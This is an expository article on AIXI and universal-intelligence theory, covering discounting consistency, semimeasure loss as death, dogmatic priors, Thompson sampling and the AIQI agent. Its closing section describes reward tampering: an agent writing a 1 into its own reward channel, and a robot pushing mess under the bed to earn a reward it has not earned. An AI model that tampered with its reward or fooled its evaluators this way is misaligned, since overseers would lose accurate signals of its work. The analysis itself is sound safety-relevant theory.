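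Suppose the agent counts only the current reward and the next one. In cycle 1, it can take 1/2 now or 2/3 in the next cycle, so it moves on, planning to take the 2/3. In cycle 2, it also counts the 3/4 available in cycle 3, so it moves on again. It does this in every cycle and earns nothing. This resembles the earlier game of waiting, except that no best policy existed in that game, while here the agent has a best plan in every cycle but drops it in the next.

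An agent with a fixed lifetime of m cycles waits until cycle m to take the prize. An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.95 takes it in cycle 4, when it is worth 4/5, because the increase to 5/6 wouldn't make up for the extra discounting. When cycle 4 arrives, the agent still prefers not to wait.

People change their plans in a similar way. An earlier version of this work, Lattimore and Hutter's *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011), cites evidence that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days but, a month later, prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. *Hyperbolic discounting*, which gives a reward n days away the weight 1/(1 + κn), can explain this. With κ = 0.2, the $100 is initially worth 100/7 ≈ $14.30 and the $110 is worth 110/7.2 ≈ $15.30, so the person prefers to wait for the $110. After 30 days, the $100 is worth its full amount and the $110 is worth only 110/1.2 ≈ $91.70,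 so the person now prefers the $100.

Lattimore and Hutter worked out exactly which weights avoid such reversals. Let d(k, t) be the weight that the agent in cycle k gives to the reward in cycle t. The agent is *time-consistent*, meaning that it never has a reason to change its plan merely because time has passed, exactly when each k has a positive number αₖ such that

d(k, t) = αₖ × d(1, t), for every t from k onwards

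In other words, the agent may rescale all its remaining weights as it ages, but it can't change their proportions.

This condition is sufficient because multiplying every remaining weight by the same positive number multiplies the value of every policy by that number, which leaves their order unchanged. It is also necessary because, if the ratio between the weights of two future cycles changes, someone can offer the agent a choice that makes its preference reverse. The choice is between a smaller reward in the earlier cycle and a larger one in the later cycle, with the ratio of the smaller to the larger set between the old and new ratios of the later weight to the earlier. In the dollar example, the weight of day 31 divided by the weight of day 30 is 0.97 at first and 0.83 a month later. The smaller amount divided by the larger is 0.91, so the agent prefers the larger amount at first and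 the smaller one a month later.

Fixed lifetimes and quadratic discounting pass the test because each cycle's weight depends only on the cycle's number and never changes. Any other fixed list of weights also passes. If the weight instead depends only on the delay, t − k, only geometric discounting passes, because each extra cycle of delay must multiply the weight by the same factor. The economist Robert Strotz proved this for continuous time in 1955.

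Small inconsistencies in the weights cause little loss. Lattimore and Hutter show that the agent's loss, measured by its original weights, is at most the sum of the changes in its weights from one cycle to the next, plus an arbitrarily small term for the distant future. For example, an agent with γ = 0.95 and rewards between 0 and 1 that can calculate only 100 cycles ahead has a moving horizon, but it loses at most about 0.12 out of a possible total of about 19. In the prize game, by contrast, a weight jumps from 0 to 1 in every cycle, and the agent loses all the reward it could have had.

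Lattimore and Hutter treat the present and future selves of an agent that knows its preferences will change as players in a game, each of whom chooses one action. In their example, the agent can take a reward of 4 now or move on for a reward of 1. If it moves on, its next self chooses between a reward of 3 at once and a reward of 1 followed by 3. The first self gives the three cycles weights of 2, 1 and 2, so it values taking the 4 at 8, moving on and then taking the immediate 3 at 5, and moving on and then waiting for the 3 at 9. It prefers the last option, but its next self gives the last two cycles weights of 3 and 1. The next self therefore values the immediate 3 at 9 and the alternative at 6, and will take the immediate 3. Since moving on would then be worth only 5 to the first self, it does better to take the 4, which is worth 8.

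Lattimore and Hutter prove that such a game always has an equilibrium, a policy under which no single self would want to change its own action. There may be several. In the prize game with a horizon of 2, one equilibrium is to take the prize in any odd cycle and another is to take it in any even cycle. The first self prefers the even cycles, which give it 2/3 instead of 1/2, but both policies meet the definition equally well. Lattimore and Hutter regard this as another reason to use time-consistent weights. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* uses the same approach for agents whose γ changes over time.

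*Generalised Discount Functions* (2017) reproduced several of these results in simulation, though they are theorems, so experiments can't add much to them. The paper added adjustable discounting to the AIXIjs software and compared geometric, hyperbolic and power discounting (the family that includes 1/t²) for an agent in a simple MDP that it already knew.

### Probabilities that don't add up to 1

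The recursion so far requires a percept at every step. Universal agents such as AIXI can't count on this, because their hypotheses include every program that could be generating their percepts, and some of those programs stop responding.

For example, a program might answer the first nine actions promptly and then, before it answers the tenth, search for an odd number that equals the sum of its smaller divisors. Nobody knows whether such a number exists, and if it doesn't, the program will search forever and the tenth percept will never arrive. Identifying all the programs that get stuck is a version of Turing's halting problem, which no general method can solve. As Wyeth and Hutter explain, the agent therefore can't remove these programs from its list.

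A hypothesis that may fall silent is a *semimeasure*. After some histories, its probabilities for the next percept add up to less than 1. The difference is the *semimeasure loss*:

L(h a) = 1 − Σ μ(e | h a), over every possible percept e

If one program has a quarter of the agent's belief and gets stuck in the next cycle, while all the other programs respond, the mixture has a loss of 1/4.

The recursion still works unchanged, but the missing probability adds nothing to the sum, so a future without percepts counts as one with a total reward of 0. If 5% of the probability is lost in every cycle, an agent that doesn't discount behaves as if it had γ = 0.95. Lattimore and Hutter mention the same connection in reverse. Geometric discounting can be justified philosophically by supposing that the agent dies in each cycle with probability 1 − γ and doesn't care what happens afterwards.

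### A perilous environment

A constant loss affects all policies equally, but the effect can differ between policies when the agent's actions influence the loss, as in Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment. The agent chooses 1 or 2 in each cycle and receives a reward equal to its choice, but whenever it chooses 2, there is a 1/2 chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The reward in cycle t has weight 2⁻ᵗ.

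An agent that always chooses 1 is safe, and its value is

1 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 1

An agent that always chooses 2 has a 2⁻ᵗ chance of receiving the reward in cycle t. Multiplying this by the weight gives 4⁻ᵗ, so its value is

2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3

The safe policy is better, but subtracting 3 from every reward makes the risky policy better. Choosing 1 then earns −2 and choosing 2 earns −1, so the safe policy is worth −2 × 1 = −2 and the risky policy is worth −1 × 1/3 = −1/3.

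Lowering every reward by the same amount preserved the best choices earlier because a percept always arrived, so every policy lost the same total. Here, the safe policy loses 3 but the risky policy loses only 1, because the risky policy can expect to receive only a third of the weighted rewards. A silent future still counts as zero, while all the other rewards are now below zero.

### Missing probability as death

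Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the loss as the agent's probability of dying. Death means that the agent receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. They show that an explicit *death state* can replace the loss. The agent enters this state with the missing probability and can never leave, so the probabilities add up to 1. If the reward in the death state is 0, every policy has the same value as before.

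The order reverses because we subtracted 3 from the other rewards but implicitly left the reward for death at 0. In the perilous environment, 2/3 of the risky policy's total weight falls in the death state. If we subtract 3 there as well, the policy's value is −1/3 − 3 × 2/3 = −7/3, which is below the safe policy's −2, and the original order returns.

Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment never takes an action that is certain to kill it immediately, provided that rewards are never negative and at least one action has a positive value. They also prove that if all rewards are negative, the agent takes such an action whenever one is available. Changing the range of rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 turns death from the worst possible outcome into the best.

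Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest a safety mechanism in which an agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough, without its designers having to specify a trigger. They accept that a suicidal agent would pose its own risk and that giving it a relatively safe way to end itself is a serious design problem. Their theorems also don't show whether an agent would become able to destroy itself before it became dangerous to others.

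An agent that doesn't know its environment has to estimate the risk of death, and its estimate falls the longer it survives, even if the real risk stays the same. Suppose an agent gives equal odds to the perilous environment and to a harmless copy that always delivers the reward. Each time it chooses 2 and survives, the odds in favour of the harmless copy double, so after ten such choices they are 1,024 to 1. If the environment is perilous, the chance of death is still 1/2 each time. Only the agent's own death would be evidence against the harmless copy, and the agent could never learn from it. Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect.

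They prove that while the agent survives, the odds of the risky environment against its harmless copy can never rise. They also prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of dying tends to 0 in the long run, whatever the true risk. This long-run result is weaker than it seems, because an agent that keeps choosing 2 in the perilous environment eventually dies with probability 1. The steady growth in the agent's confidence that it is safe matters more, because it begins with the first lucky escape.

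The agent's confidence grows only if it takes risks. If one action is always safe and another means jumping off a cliff, an agent that never jumps learns nothing about jumping, because the safe action produces the same percepts in the deadly environment and in its harmless copy. Martin and colleagues write that AIXI learns that "it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal". It may become sure that it will go on living while still believing that a jump would kill it.

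### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter question whether the loss is related to death. A program that gets stuck stops making predictions, but it hasn't necessarily predicted the agent's death. They know of no strong argument that the loss tends to match a real chance of dying, and suggest that it is at least as natural to interpret the loss as ignorance about what comes next.

On this reading, a semimeasure stands for a set of probability distributions, called a *credal set*. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 50% and sun a probability of 30%, and leaves the remaining 20% unassigned. The credal set contains every distribution that divides that 20% between rain and sun. If a picnic is worth 10 in the sun and 0 in the rain, its expected value ranges from 3 to 5.

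To choose a single number from this range, Wyeth and Hutter use the *Choquet integral*, a way of averaging with probabilities that may not add up to 1. For the semimeasures considered here, it equals the lowest expected value in the credal set. For the picnic, it gives 3. For an agent, it counts the known probabilities as usual and assigns the probability missing at a history h to the worst continuation of h. In the earlier notation for utilities over endless histories, each loss is multiplied by low(h), the worst utility still possible.

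If the possible rewards include 0 and none is negative, the worst continuation is an endless series of zeros. The Choquet integral then equals the ordinary value, and the death and ignorance readings lead to the same behaviour. The two readings differ in the perilous environment, where the lowest reward is 1. The worst case after a silence is then a reward of 1 in every later cycle, which adds 1 × 2/3 to the value of the risky policy. Its total value is 4/3, higher than that of the safe policy. If we subtract 3 from every reward, the worst continuation gives −2 per cycle, and the risky policy's value is −1/3 − 2 × 2/3 = −5/3, which is still higher than the safe policy's.

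Another option is to *renormalise*, as Solomonoff proposed for prediction, by scaling up the remaining probabilities until they add up to 1. The agent then behaves as if a percept were certain to arrive, and the risky policy earns 2 in every cycle.

| Treatment of the missing probability | Safe policy | Risky policy | Safe, after subtracting 3 | Risky, after subtracting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death with a reward of 0 | 1 | 2/3 | −2 | −1/3 |
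| Ignorance, worst case | 1 | 4/3 | −2 | −5/3 |
| Renormalisation | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 |

Only the death reading reverses the preference. Under the other two, every value falls by exactly 3, because no probability is left with a fixed reward of 0. The worst-case value also has a technical advantage, since a program can approximate it from below in some cases where it can't approximate the value under the death reading from below.

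Neither advantage shows that an agent should plan for the worst case. Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance doesn't in itself justify pessimism, and suggest looking for a philosophically justified way to renormalise instead. Even the pessimistic agent prefers the risky policy here, because the worst future it considers still gives a reward of 1 per cycle. If the interaction ends, the agent never receives that reward, and only the death reading with the original rewards would have kept it safe.

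## What has been proved about general agents in this model?

Most of the calculations so far are for an agent that knows its environment. A general agent doesn't, so it needs a belief about its environment to plan with. In AIXI theory, that belief is a *mixture environment*, a weighted average of many candidate environments. The agent adjusts the weights as percepts arrive and plans as though the mixture were the true environment.

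### Learning which world this is

Give each candidate ν a positive starting weight w(ν), so that all the weights add up to at most 1. The mixture ξ averages the candidates' probabilities:

ξ(e₁ … eₖ ‖ a₁ … aₖ) = Σ w(ν) × ν(e₁ … eₖ ‖ a₁ … aₖ), over every candidate ν

After each percept e, Bayes' rule raises the weight of the candidates that expected it and lowers the weight of those that didn't:

new w(ν) = old w(ν) × ν(e | h a) / ξ(e | h a)

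For example, suppose an agent can pull a left arm or a right arm, and each pull earns a reward of 1 or 0. The left arm earns 1 with probability 0.8 in a generous world and 0.2 in a stingy world. The right arm earns 1 with probability 0.55 in both. The agent initially considers the two worlds equally likely. Its observations are always blank, so the reward is its only evidence about which world it is in. It pulls the left arm and earns 1.

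| World | Old weight | Chance of this reward | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Stingy | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The products add up to 0.5, the mixture's probability of a win, and dividing each by this total gives the new weights. The probability that the next left pull wins is now 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A loss would have swapped the weights and lowered the probability to 0.32.

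Planning with the mixture makes the agent explore when exploring is worthwhile. With only one pull, it should choose the right arm, which pays 0.55 on average against 0.5. With two pulls, it should start on the left and switch if it loses:

0.5 + ½ × 0.68 + ½ × 0.55 = 1.115

Two right pulls earn only 1.10. The first left pull earns 0.05 less on average than a right pull, but what the agent learns from it raises its later expected reward by more than that. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, describes AIXI's exploration this way. AIXI has no separate drive towards novelty, and it stops exploring once it is certain enough.

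### AIXI

AIXI applies this method to every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, including those that may stop producing observations and rewards. There are infinitely many such environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Hutter therefore gives more weight to simpler environments, measuring simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity.

The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. A typical record of a trillion coin tosses has a complexity of about a trillion bits, because no program can do much better than store the whole record. For an environment ν, K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that specifies its probabilities. AIXI's starting weights are

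w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

Each extra bit needed to describe an environment halves its starting weight, so 20 more bits reduce it to about a millionth. This weighting favors simple explanations, as intelligence tests do. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 is supposed to continue with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits and gives 58.

Hutter defines AIXI by replacing the known environment μ in the planning recursion with this mixture ξ. AIXI always chooses an action with the highest value under ξ, given the history so far.

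The theory requires choosing a lifetime or discount and a *reference machine*, although Hutter calls it parameter-free. The reference machine is the universal Turing machine that runs the programs whose lengths K measures. The choice of machine makes little difference to K itself. Any universal machine can imitate any other by running a fixed translation program, so changing the machine changes every complexity by at most a constant.

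### One score for every task

Legg and Hutter's measure of *universal intelligence* uses the same weights to score an agent from outside. The score of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), over every computable reward-summable environment μ

where V(π, μ) is the policy's expected total reward in μ. Neither the weights nor any policy's total reward can add up to more than 1, so the score lies between 0 and 1.

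Because reward has its own channel, the formula can be used to score one fixed policy on every computable task. Each environment's reward is the same kind of number, so results from chess, prediction and navigation can be summed. If each agent supplied its own utility function, the scores would measure success at different goals.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because it fails at almost everything except chess, and chess has only a small share of the total weight. Legg and Hutter's simple agent that keeps statistics on its rewards would score higher, because it can exploit some of the patterns in many environments. AIXI maximises this weighted average and so gets the highest possible score, apart from small differences in the class of environments.

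Hibbard objected to the weighting because it counts easy environments more than difficult ones. He proposed arranging environments in sets of increasing difficulty and measuring an agent by the hardest set it can pass. The mathematics supports his description of the weighting. Suppose a task is difficult when even its simplest good policy is complex. Then a simple environment with a fixed lifetime can't be very difficult, because a short description of the environment plus a standard planning routine is a short program for a good policy. That program might take enormously long to run, but the measure ignores computing time. Also, for any reference machine, finitely many environments have 99% of the total weight, so an agent could fail in all the infinitely many others and lose almost nothing.

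### What AIXI is guaranteed to achieve

The most reliable guarantee is that the mixture gives every possible history at least w(μ) times its true probability, where w(μ) is the starting weight of the true environment μ. If w(μ) is 1/1,024, the mixture's probability for the whole history is always at least 1/1,024 of the true one, however long the agent runs. Prediction errors multiply over time, so if the agent kept making bad predictions, the mixture's probability would eventually fall below this limit.

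*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) reviews the result that AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value with probability 1. This covers only the actions AIXI takes, so it may remain wrong forever about the actions it avoids.

Another guarantee is *Pareto optimality*, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The proof takes a few lines. Suppose some policy π did at least as well as AIXI everywhere and better in environment ρ. Every weight is positive, so averaging over all environments would give

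Σ w(ν) × V(π, ν) > Σ w(ν) × V(AIXI, ν)

But AIXI has the highest possible weighted average, so there can be no such policy.

Hutter also proved that AIXI is *self-optimising* wherever this is possible. Suppose some policy has produced histories in a class of environments. An agent that continues these histories is self-optimising if, in every environment of the class, the gap between its value and the best possible value shrinks to 0 with probability 1. Kim and Lee (2026) restate Hutter's theorem in *A Model-Free Universal AI*. If any agent is self-optimising in this sense, so is the agent that is optimal for a mixture over the class.

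In the two-arm example, suppose a teacher keeps pulling both arms. After watching long enough, an agent with a mixture over the two worlds will almost certainly know which arm is better, and it will choose that arm if it takes over. If the teacher pulls only the right arm, no successor can know whether the left one is better, so the theorem gives no guarantee in that case.

The condition is hardest to meet when the agent must learn from its own history, since it may have avoided the informative actions. The condition can be met in *ergodic* MDPs, where the agent can always return to every state, if the agent also looks further ahead as it ages. It can then start learning from scratch at any age, and the time this takes becomes negligible compared with the time it cares about. Leike and Hutter call this class a notable exception to their negative results.

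### A choice that nobody can get right

The class of all computable environments is too broad for any agent to do well in all of it. Consider two worlds in which only the first action matters:

| First action | Reward in world A | Reward in world B |
|---|---|---|
| left | 1 forever | 0 forever |
| right | 0 forever | 1 forever |

If values are scaled so that a reward of 1 in every cycle is worth 1, a policy that goes left first with probability p is worth p in world A and 1 − p in world B. These add up to 1, so no policy can be close to the best in both worlds. The most a policy can guarantee is 1/2, which it gets by tossing a coin. A cleverer agent can't guarantee more, because the only evidence about which world it is in arrives after the choice.

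Any positive result must therefore restrict the worlds, average over them, or ignore early mistakes. *Asymptotic optimality* ignores early mistakes and requires only that the gap between the agent's value and the best value still available shrink to 0. An agent that chooses badly in the first cycle meets this standard from the second cycle on, because every remaining action earns 0 and so is optimal.

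Orseau showed that AIXI fails to meet even this lenient standard. It isn't asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, because in some of them it stops exploring too soon.

### How a belief can protect itself

The arms show how this happens. Suppose the agent starts with a weight of only 1/20 on the generous world and discounts geometrically with γ = 0.9. Its first left pull would earn 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.23 on average. Even if that one pull revealed the truth with certainty, the agent could then expect only 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.55 = 0.5625 per cycle. With the weights scaled to add up to 1, pulling left first would therefore be worth at most

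0.1 × 0.23 + 0.9 × 0.5625 ≈ 0.529

Pulling right forever is worth 0.55. The agent pulls right and learns nothing about the left arm, so it faces the same decision in the next cycle and makes the same choice. If the world is generous, it loses 0.25 per cycle on average for the rest of its life. The agent makes no calculation error, but it never corrects its starting weights.

A bad choice of reference machine does less damage in pure prediction, where the evidence doesn't depend on what the predictor believes. For a sequence that a program can print, the number of wrong predictions is at most proportional to the sequence's complexity, and changing the reference machine adds only a constant to that complexity. An agent's beliefs, however, determine which evidence it collects. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI therefore can have no equivalent protection.

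Their main construction is the *dogmatic prior*, where a prior is a set of starting weights. Take any computable policy π, such as "always do nothing", and an ordinary universal mixture ξ. Define a new environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent does anything else, ν gives it a reward of 0, and it does so forever. Now combine the two, for some small positive number ε:

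ξ′ = ½ ν + (ε/2) ξ

This is also a universal mixture, since every environment still has positive weight. While the agent follows π, both parts predict the same percepts, so their weights, scaled to add up to 1, remain 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε).

With ε = 0.01, these are about 0.99 and 0.01. Disobeying π earns nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its value under ξ′ is at most 0.01/1.01 ≈ 0.0099. Following π has the same value under ξ′ as under ξ. If this value exceeds 0.01, the only optimal action is the one π prescribes.

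AIXI with a dogmatic prior for a policy π departs from π only once it expects π to yield almost no reward. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, such a prior can keep AIXI following a policy that gets only a third of the bits right, although guessing at random would get half. In a bandit problem, it can keep AIXI on any arm that sometimes gives a reward.

A designer could try to rule out such priors by allowing only natural reference machines, but would need a way to tell which machines are natural. One possible test is whether two machines can imitate each other with short translation programs. By Leike and Hutter's count, the dogmatic machine with ε = 0.01 needs only about 7 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. The ordinary machine needs more to imitate the dogmatic one, because its translation program must describe π and ε. The test is circular, though,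 because it requires a machine already accepted as natural. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to avoid this circularity by looking for a stable distribution over machines that simulate one another, and found that none exists.

The *indifference prior* applies to agents with a fixed lifetime of m cycles. Suppose there are two actions. The reference machine starts every program with m random bits, one for each cycle, and each bit determines whether the environment receives the agent's action or the opposite one. Whatever the agent does, the environment is equally likely to receive either action. The percepts therefore don't depend on the agent's choices, so every policy is optimal and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. This machine is easier to reject as unnatural, because its design depends on the agent's lifetime and it has no programs of m bits or fewer.

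### What remains of the optimality results

Leike and Hutter also prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. If a rival policy does better than a policy π in some environment, the two must choose different actions after some history. There is a computable environment that reproduces this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse there, so it does not Pareto dominate π. Pareto optimality therefore can't distinguish AIXI from a policy that always does nothing or one designed to fail.

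Universal intelligence distinguishes between policies, but how it ranks them depends on the reference machine. Suppose AIXI, built on one machine, starts with left. Choose another machine that gives 99.9% of the weight to a world where starting with left earns a reward of 0 forever and any other first action earns 1 forever. On this second machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any policy with a different first action scores at least 0.999. Conversely, for any computable policy, some machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, although they allow that it may still serve as a gold standard.

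Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use the score as informal support for their definitions of two levels of AI. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is roughly as capable as a median human on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. They place both on the continuum of Legg and Hutter's score, with AIXI as its incomputable upper end, but say they don't mean this use of the score literally. They also point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so a fair comparison with a trained model would first give AIXI the same training data.

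The score's dependence on the machine makes this continuum less definite. Each machine gives a ranking with a highest possible score, but two machines may rank the same two systems in opposite orders. Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice. They also mention the criticism that an average over all computable worlds isn't what matters for systems meant to be useful in ours. Limiting the score to tasks of human interest would address this criticism, but a strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees.

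### Acting on a random guess

Adding deliberate exploration can overcome a bad prior. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, adapt a method that William Thompson proposed in 1933 for choosing between uncertain options. The agent keeps a mixture, as AIXI does, but doesn't plan with the average. It repeats three steps:

1. Draw one candidate environment at random, using the current weights as probabilities.
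2. Follow the best policy for that candidate for one *effective horizon*, a period long enough to include nearly all of the discounted weight.
3. Update the weights and draw again.

With γ = 0.9, a period of 29 cycles includes just over 95% of the discounted weight. The agent with a weight of 1/20 on the generous world will draw that world about once in every 20 attempts and then pull left 29 times. Each win multiplies the odds of the generous world by 4, and each loss divides them by 4. If the world is generous, the agent can expect about 23 wins and 6 losses, which multiply the odds by 4¹⁷, or about 17 billion, so the prior that kept the other agent on the right arm forever only delays this one.

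Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap between this agent's value and the best possible value shrinks to 0 in every environment in the class. They assume that the candidate environments can be listed, that the true environment is on the list with a positive weight, that there are finitely many actions and percepts, that rewards are bounded, and that the discount weights have a finite sum. The environment may depend on the entire history in any way, and the agent need not be able to return to earlier situations.

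The proof relies on the agent having some chance of following the best policy for any candidate that keeps a positive weight. Over time, the remaining candidates come to agree about what happens under the agent's actual, partly random behaviour, which includes these policies. If a candidate made substantially wrong predictions about one of them, the agent would eventually find out by following that policy. The best policy for a randomly drawn candidate is therefore likely to be nearly the best for the true environment too.

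The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and the gap may keep reappearing. In a counterexample from the same paper, one action always earns 1/2, and the agent considers it possible that, after some unknown cycle, taking the other action twice in a row will lead to a better reward. This never happens in the true environment, but the agent can never rule it out, so it keeps checking. Halfway through each check, switching back would be better than continuing, and with γ = 0.9 the gap is then at least 0.045. The checks become rarer, so the expected gap tends to 0, but with probability 1 the agent makes infinitely many of them. Lattimore and Hutter had already proved that no deterministic policy can make the gap tend to 0 in every computable environment.

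### When mistakes can be repaired

Convergence of this kind doesn't limit what the agent loses while learning. *Regret* measures this loss as the total undiscounted reward the best policy would have earned minus the total the agent earned. In worlds A and B above, if an agent starts with the wrong action, its regret grows by 1 every cycle, forever.

Leike and colleagues show that the average regret per cycle tends to 0 under two further conditions. The first is that the discount weights must all be positive and decreasing, and the horizon must grow more slowly than the agent's age. Quadratic discounting does not meet this condition because its horizon grows in proportion to age, so an agent could spend a constant share of its life exploring.

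The second condition is *recoverability*. If an agent has behaved as badly as possible until now and then switches to the best policy, the loss it cannot recover must shrink to 0 as time passes. Worlds A and B violate this. Geometric discounting makes the condition very hard to meet, because the horizon stays the same length and recovery has to become faster and faster. If the horizon grows roughly with the square root of the agent's age, any POMDP with finitely many states meets the condition, provided the agent can always get from any relevant state to any other.

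Without recoverability, the guarantee gives the agent no reason to avoid traps. Leike and colleagues point out that an asymptotically optimal agent even has to explore every trap, in case it contains a high reward. Exploring can also yield less reward than not exploring, even when every action is reversible. Suppose there are 101 arms, where the first always gives a reward of 0.99, one of the others always gives 1, and the remaining 99 give nothing. Over 100 cycles, an agent that always pulls the first arm gets a total of 1 less than an agent that knows the best arm. Thompson sampling tries about 50 arms before finding the best one, and gets about 50 less.

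A designer can combine the two approaches because AIXI's mixture is itself one of the environments in AIXI's class, and so can be given nearly all the starting weight. The agent then acts like AIXI most of the time and gets nearly the highest possible universal intelligence score on that reference machine. It still occasionally draws other candidates, which preserves the asymptotic guarantee.

### How far from computable?

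No program can run AIXI. Finding the complexity K of an environment requires knowing which shorter programs eventually produce it, and that would require solving the halting problem. An estimate of K can fall when a shorter program is found, but there is no general way to know that the latest estimate is final.

Hutter described AIXI as "only asymptotically computable". Something is *limit-computable* if a program can keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right one, even if nobody can tell when it has settled. The later paper *On the Computability of AIXI* showed that AIXI with an infinite horizon is not even limit-computable, but that a version that comes within any fixed positive distance of the best value is.

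A small tolerance helps when actions are nearly tied. Suppose two actions have exactly the same value, and a program keeps improving its estimates of both. Which estimate is higher may keep changing forever, so a program that always picks the action with the higher estimate may never settle. A program that switches only when the other action's estimate is higher by more than 0.01 will eventually stop switching, because both estimates converge. Its final choice is within 0.01 of the best, but an agent that has to act by a deadline can't know whether it has reached it.

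Computable policies can still come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. Leike and Hutter construct a policy that stores AIXI's actions for the first k cycles in a table and acts arbitrarily afterwards. With γ = 0.95, 90 cycles are enough to come within 0.01 of AIXI's score, but the table needs about 10²⁷ entries even if only two percepts are possible. The table is finite, so some program contains it, but this doesn't show how to fill it in.

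Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most l bits that use at most t steps per cycle, and relies on formal proofs about them. He shows that it is at least as good, in a precise sense, as any other agent within these limits. Its computing time is of the order of t × 2ˡ, so adding one bit to l doubles it. Bad priors affect AIXItl too. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* constructs a "Gödel prior" that prevents it from taking any action.

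### Predicting returns instead of percepts

The agents described so far all learn a model of the environment and use it to plan. Most practical reinforcement learning is *model-free*: it learns directly how good actions are. Kim and Lee present AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction) as the first model-free agent proved to be near-optimal in general environments.

For each available action, AIQI predicts its own *return*, the discounted sum of the rewards in the next H cycles, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It rounds returns down to one of M levels so that it only has to predict a finite set of symbols. Like AIXI, it learns its predictions with a mixture, but the candidates in the mixture are rules for predicting returns, and it never simulates what the environment will do next. With probability 1 − τ, AIQI takes the action with the highest predicted return, and otherwise picks an action at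 random.

The return that follows an action isn't known until H cycles later, but a predictor needs each symbol before it can predict the next. Kim and Lee therefore write a return into the history only once every N cycles, where N is at least H, so that each return is complete before the next one is due. AIQI uses N such predictors in rotation, so it can make a prediction in every cycle.

The guarantee is that, with probability 1, the gap between AIQI's value and the best possible value eventually stays below any chosen positive tolerance, apart from an arbitrarily small excess. For a tolerance of 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the theorem's conditions give these settings:

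| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance of a random action, τ | at most 1 in 1,000 |
| Levels of return, M | at least 1,000 |
| Cycles in each return, H | 66 |
| Rotation of predictors, N | at least 104 |

The proof first shows that the predictions become accurate for AIQI's own behaviour. Its random actions ensure that this accuracy extends to any short sequence of actions it might try. AIQI can then gain very little by changing only its current action and continuing as usual afterwards. To get from this small one-step gain to the best possible policy, Kim and Lee use the inequality

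gap now ≤ one-step gain + γ × expected gap in the next cycle

Applying it repeatedly replaces the gap in the next cycle with further small one-step gains and a remainder that shrinks by a factor of γ each time.

The main assumption, called a *grain of truth*, is that the mixture contains a rule that correctly predicts AIQI's returns. This is hard to ensure because AIQI's returns depend on its future actions, which depend on its predictions, which in turn depend on the mixture. The correct rule therefore has to describe an agent whose mixture contains that same rule. Kim and Lee obtain a suitable class of rules from *reflective oracles*, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that may consult the oracle, and that answer randomly where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. This construction doesn't make AIQI an ordinary computable program, even though AIQI avoids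 planning.

AIQI also lacks AIXI's self-optimising property. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a bench, which gives a reward of 0.5, and a door. The door leads to two buttons, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0. A teacher who goes through the door presses the good button one time in ten. An agent that learns a model from the teacher's history can work out that the best plan is to open the door and press the good button. AIQI learns from the same history that opening the door gives an average reward of 0.1, so it would choose the bench.

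Once AIQI acts for itself, its random actions can correct this mistake, but it never stops taking them, even when they are dangerous. With two actions and τ = 0.001, AIQI picks each action at random about once every 2,000 cycles. If one of them is always fatal, AIQI will eventually take it with probability 1. This doesn't contradict the theorem. Before the fatal action, the discounted loss from such a small risk stays within the tolerance, and after it no policy can do better.

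## What happens when the agent can affect its own score signal?

All of these guarantees concern the reward the agent receives, and nothing in Hutter's model restricts what causes that reward. In some environments, one action solves the task while another writes a 1 where the agent reads its reward. AIXI's mixture gives such environments positive weight, and if writing the 1 yields more reward than solving the task, the optimal policy is to write it. This isn't an error by the model's own standard, because value includes rewards regardless of their cause.

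### Intended, sent and received rewards

The model has one reward number, but we need three to describe what has gone wrong. The *intended reward* is what the designer would want the agent to get, given all the facts. The *sent reward* is what a human judge or a program issues. The *received reward* is what arrives in the agent's percept.

Suppose a robot has to tidy a bedroom, and each evening its owner looks in and presses a button marked 1 or 0.

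| What the robot does | Intended | Sent | Received |
|---|---|---|---|
| tidies the room | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| pushes the mess under the bed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
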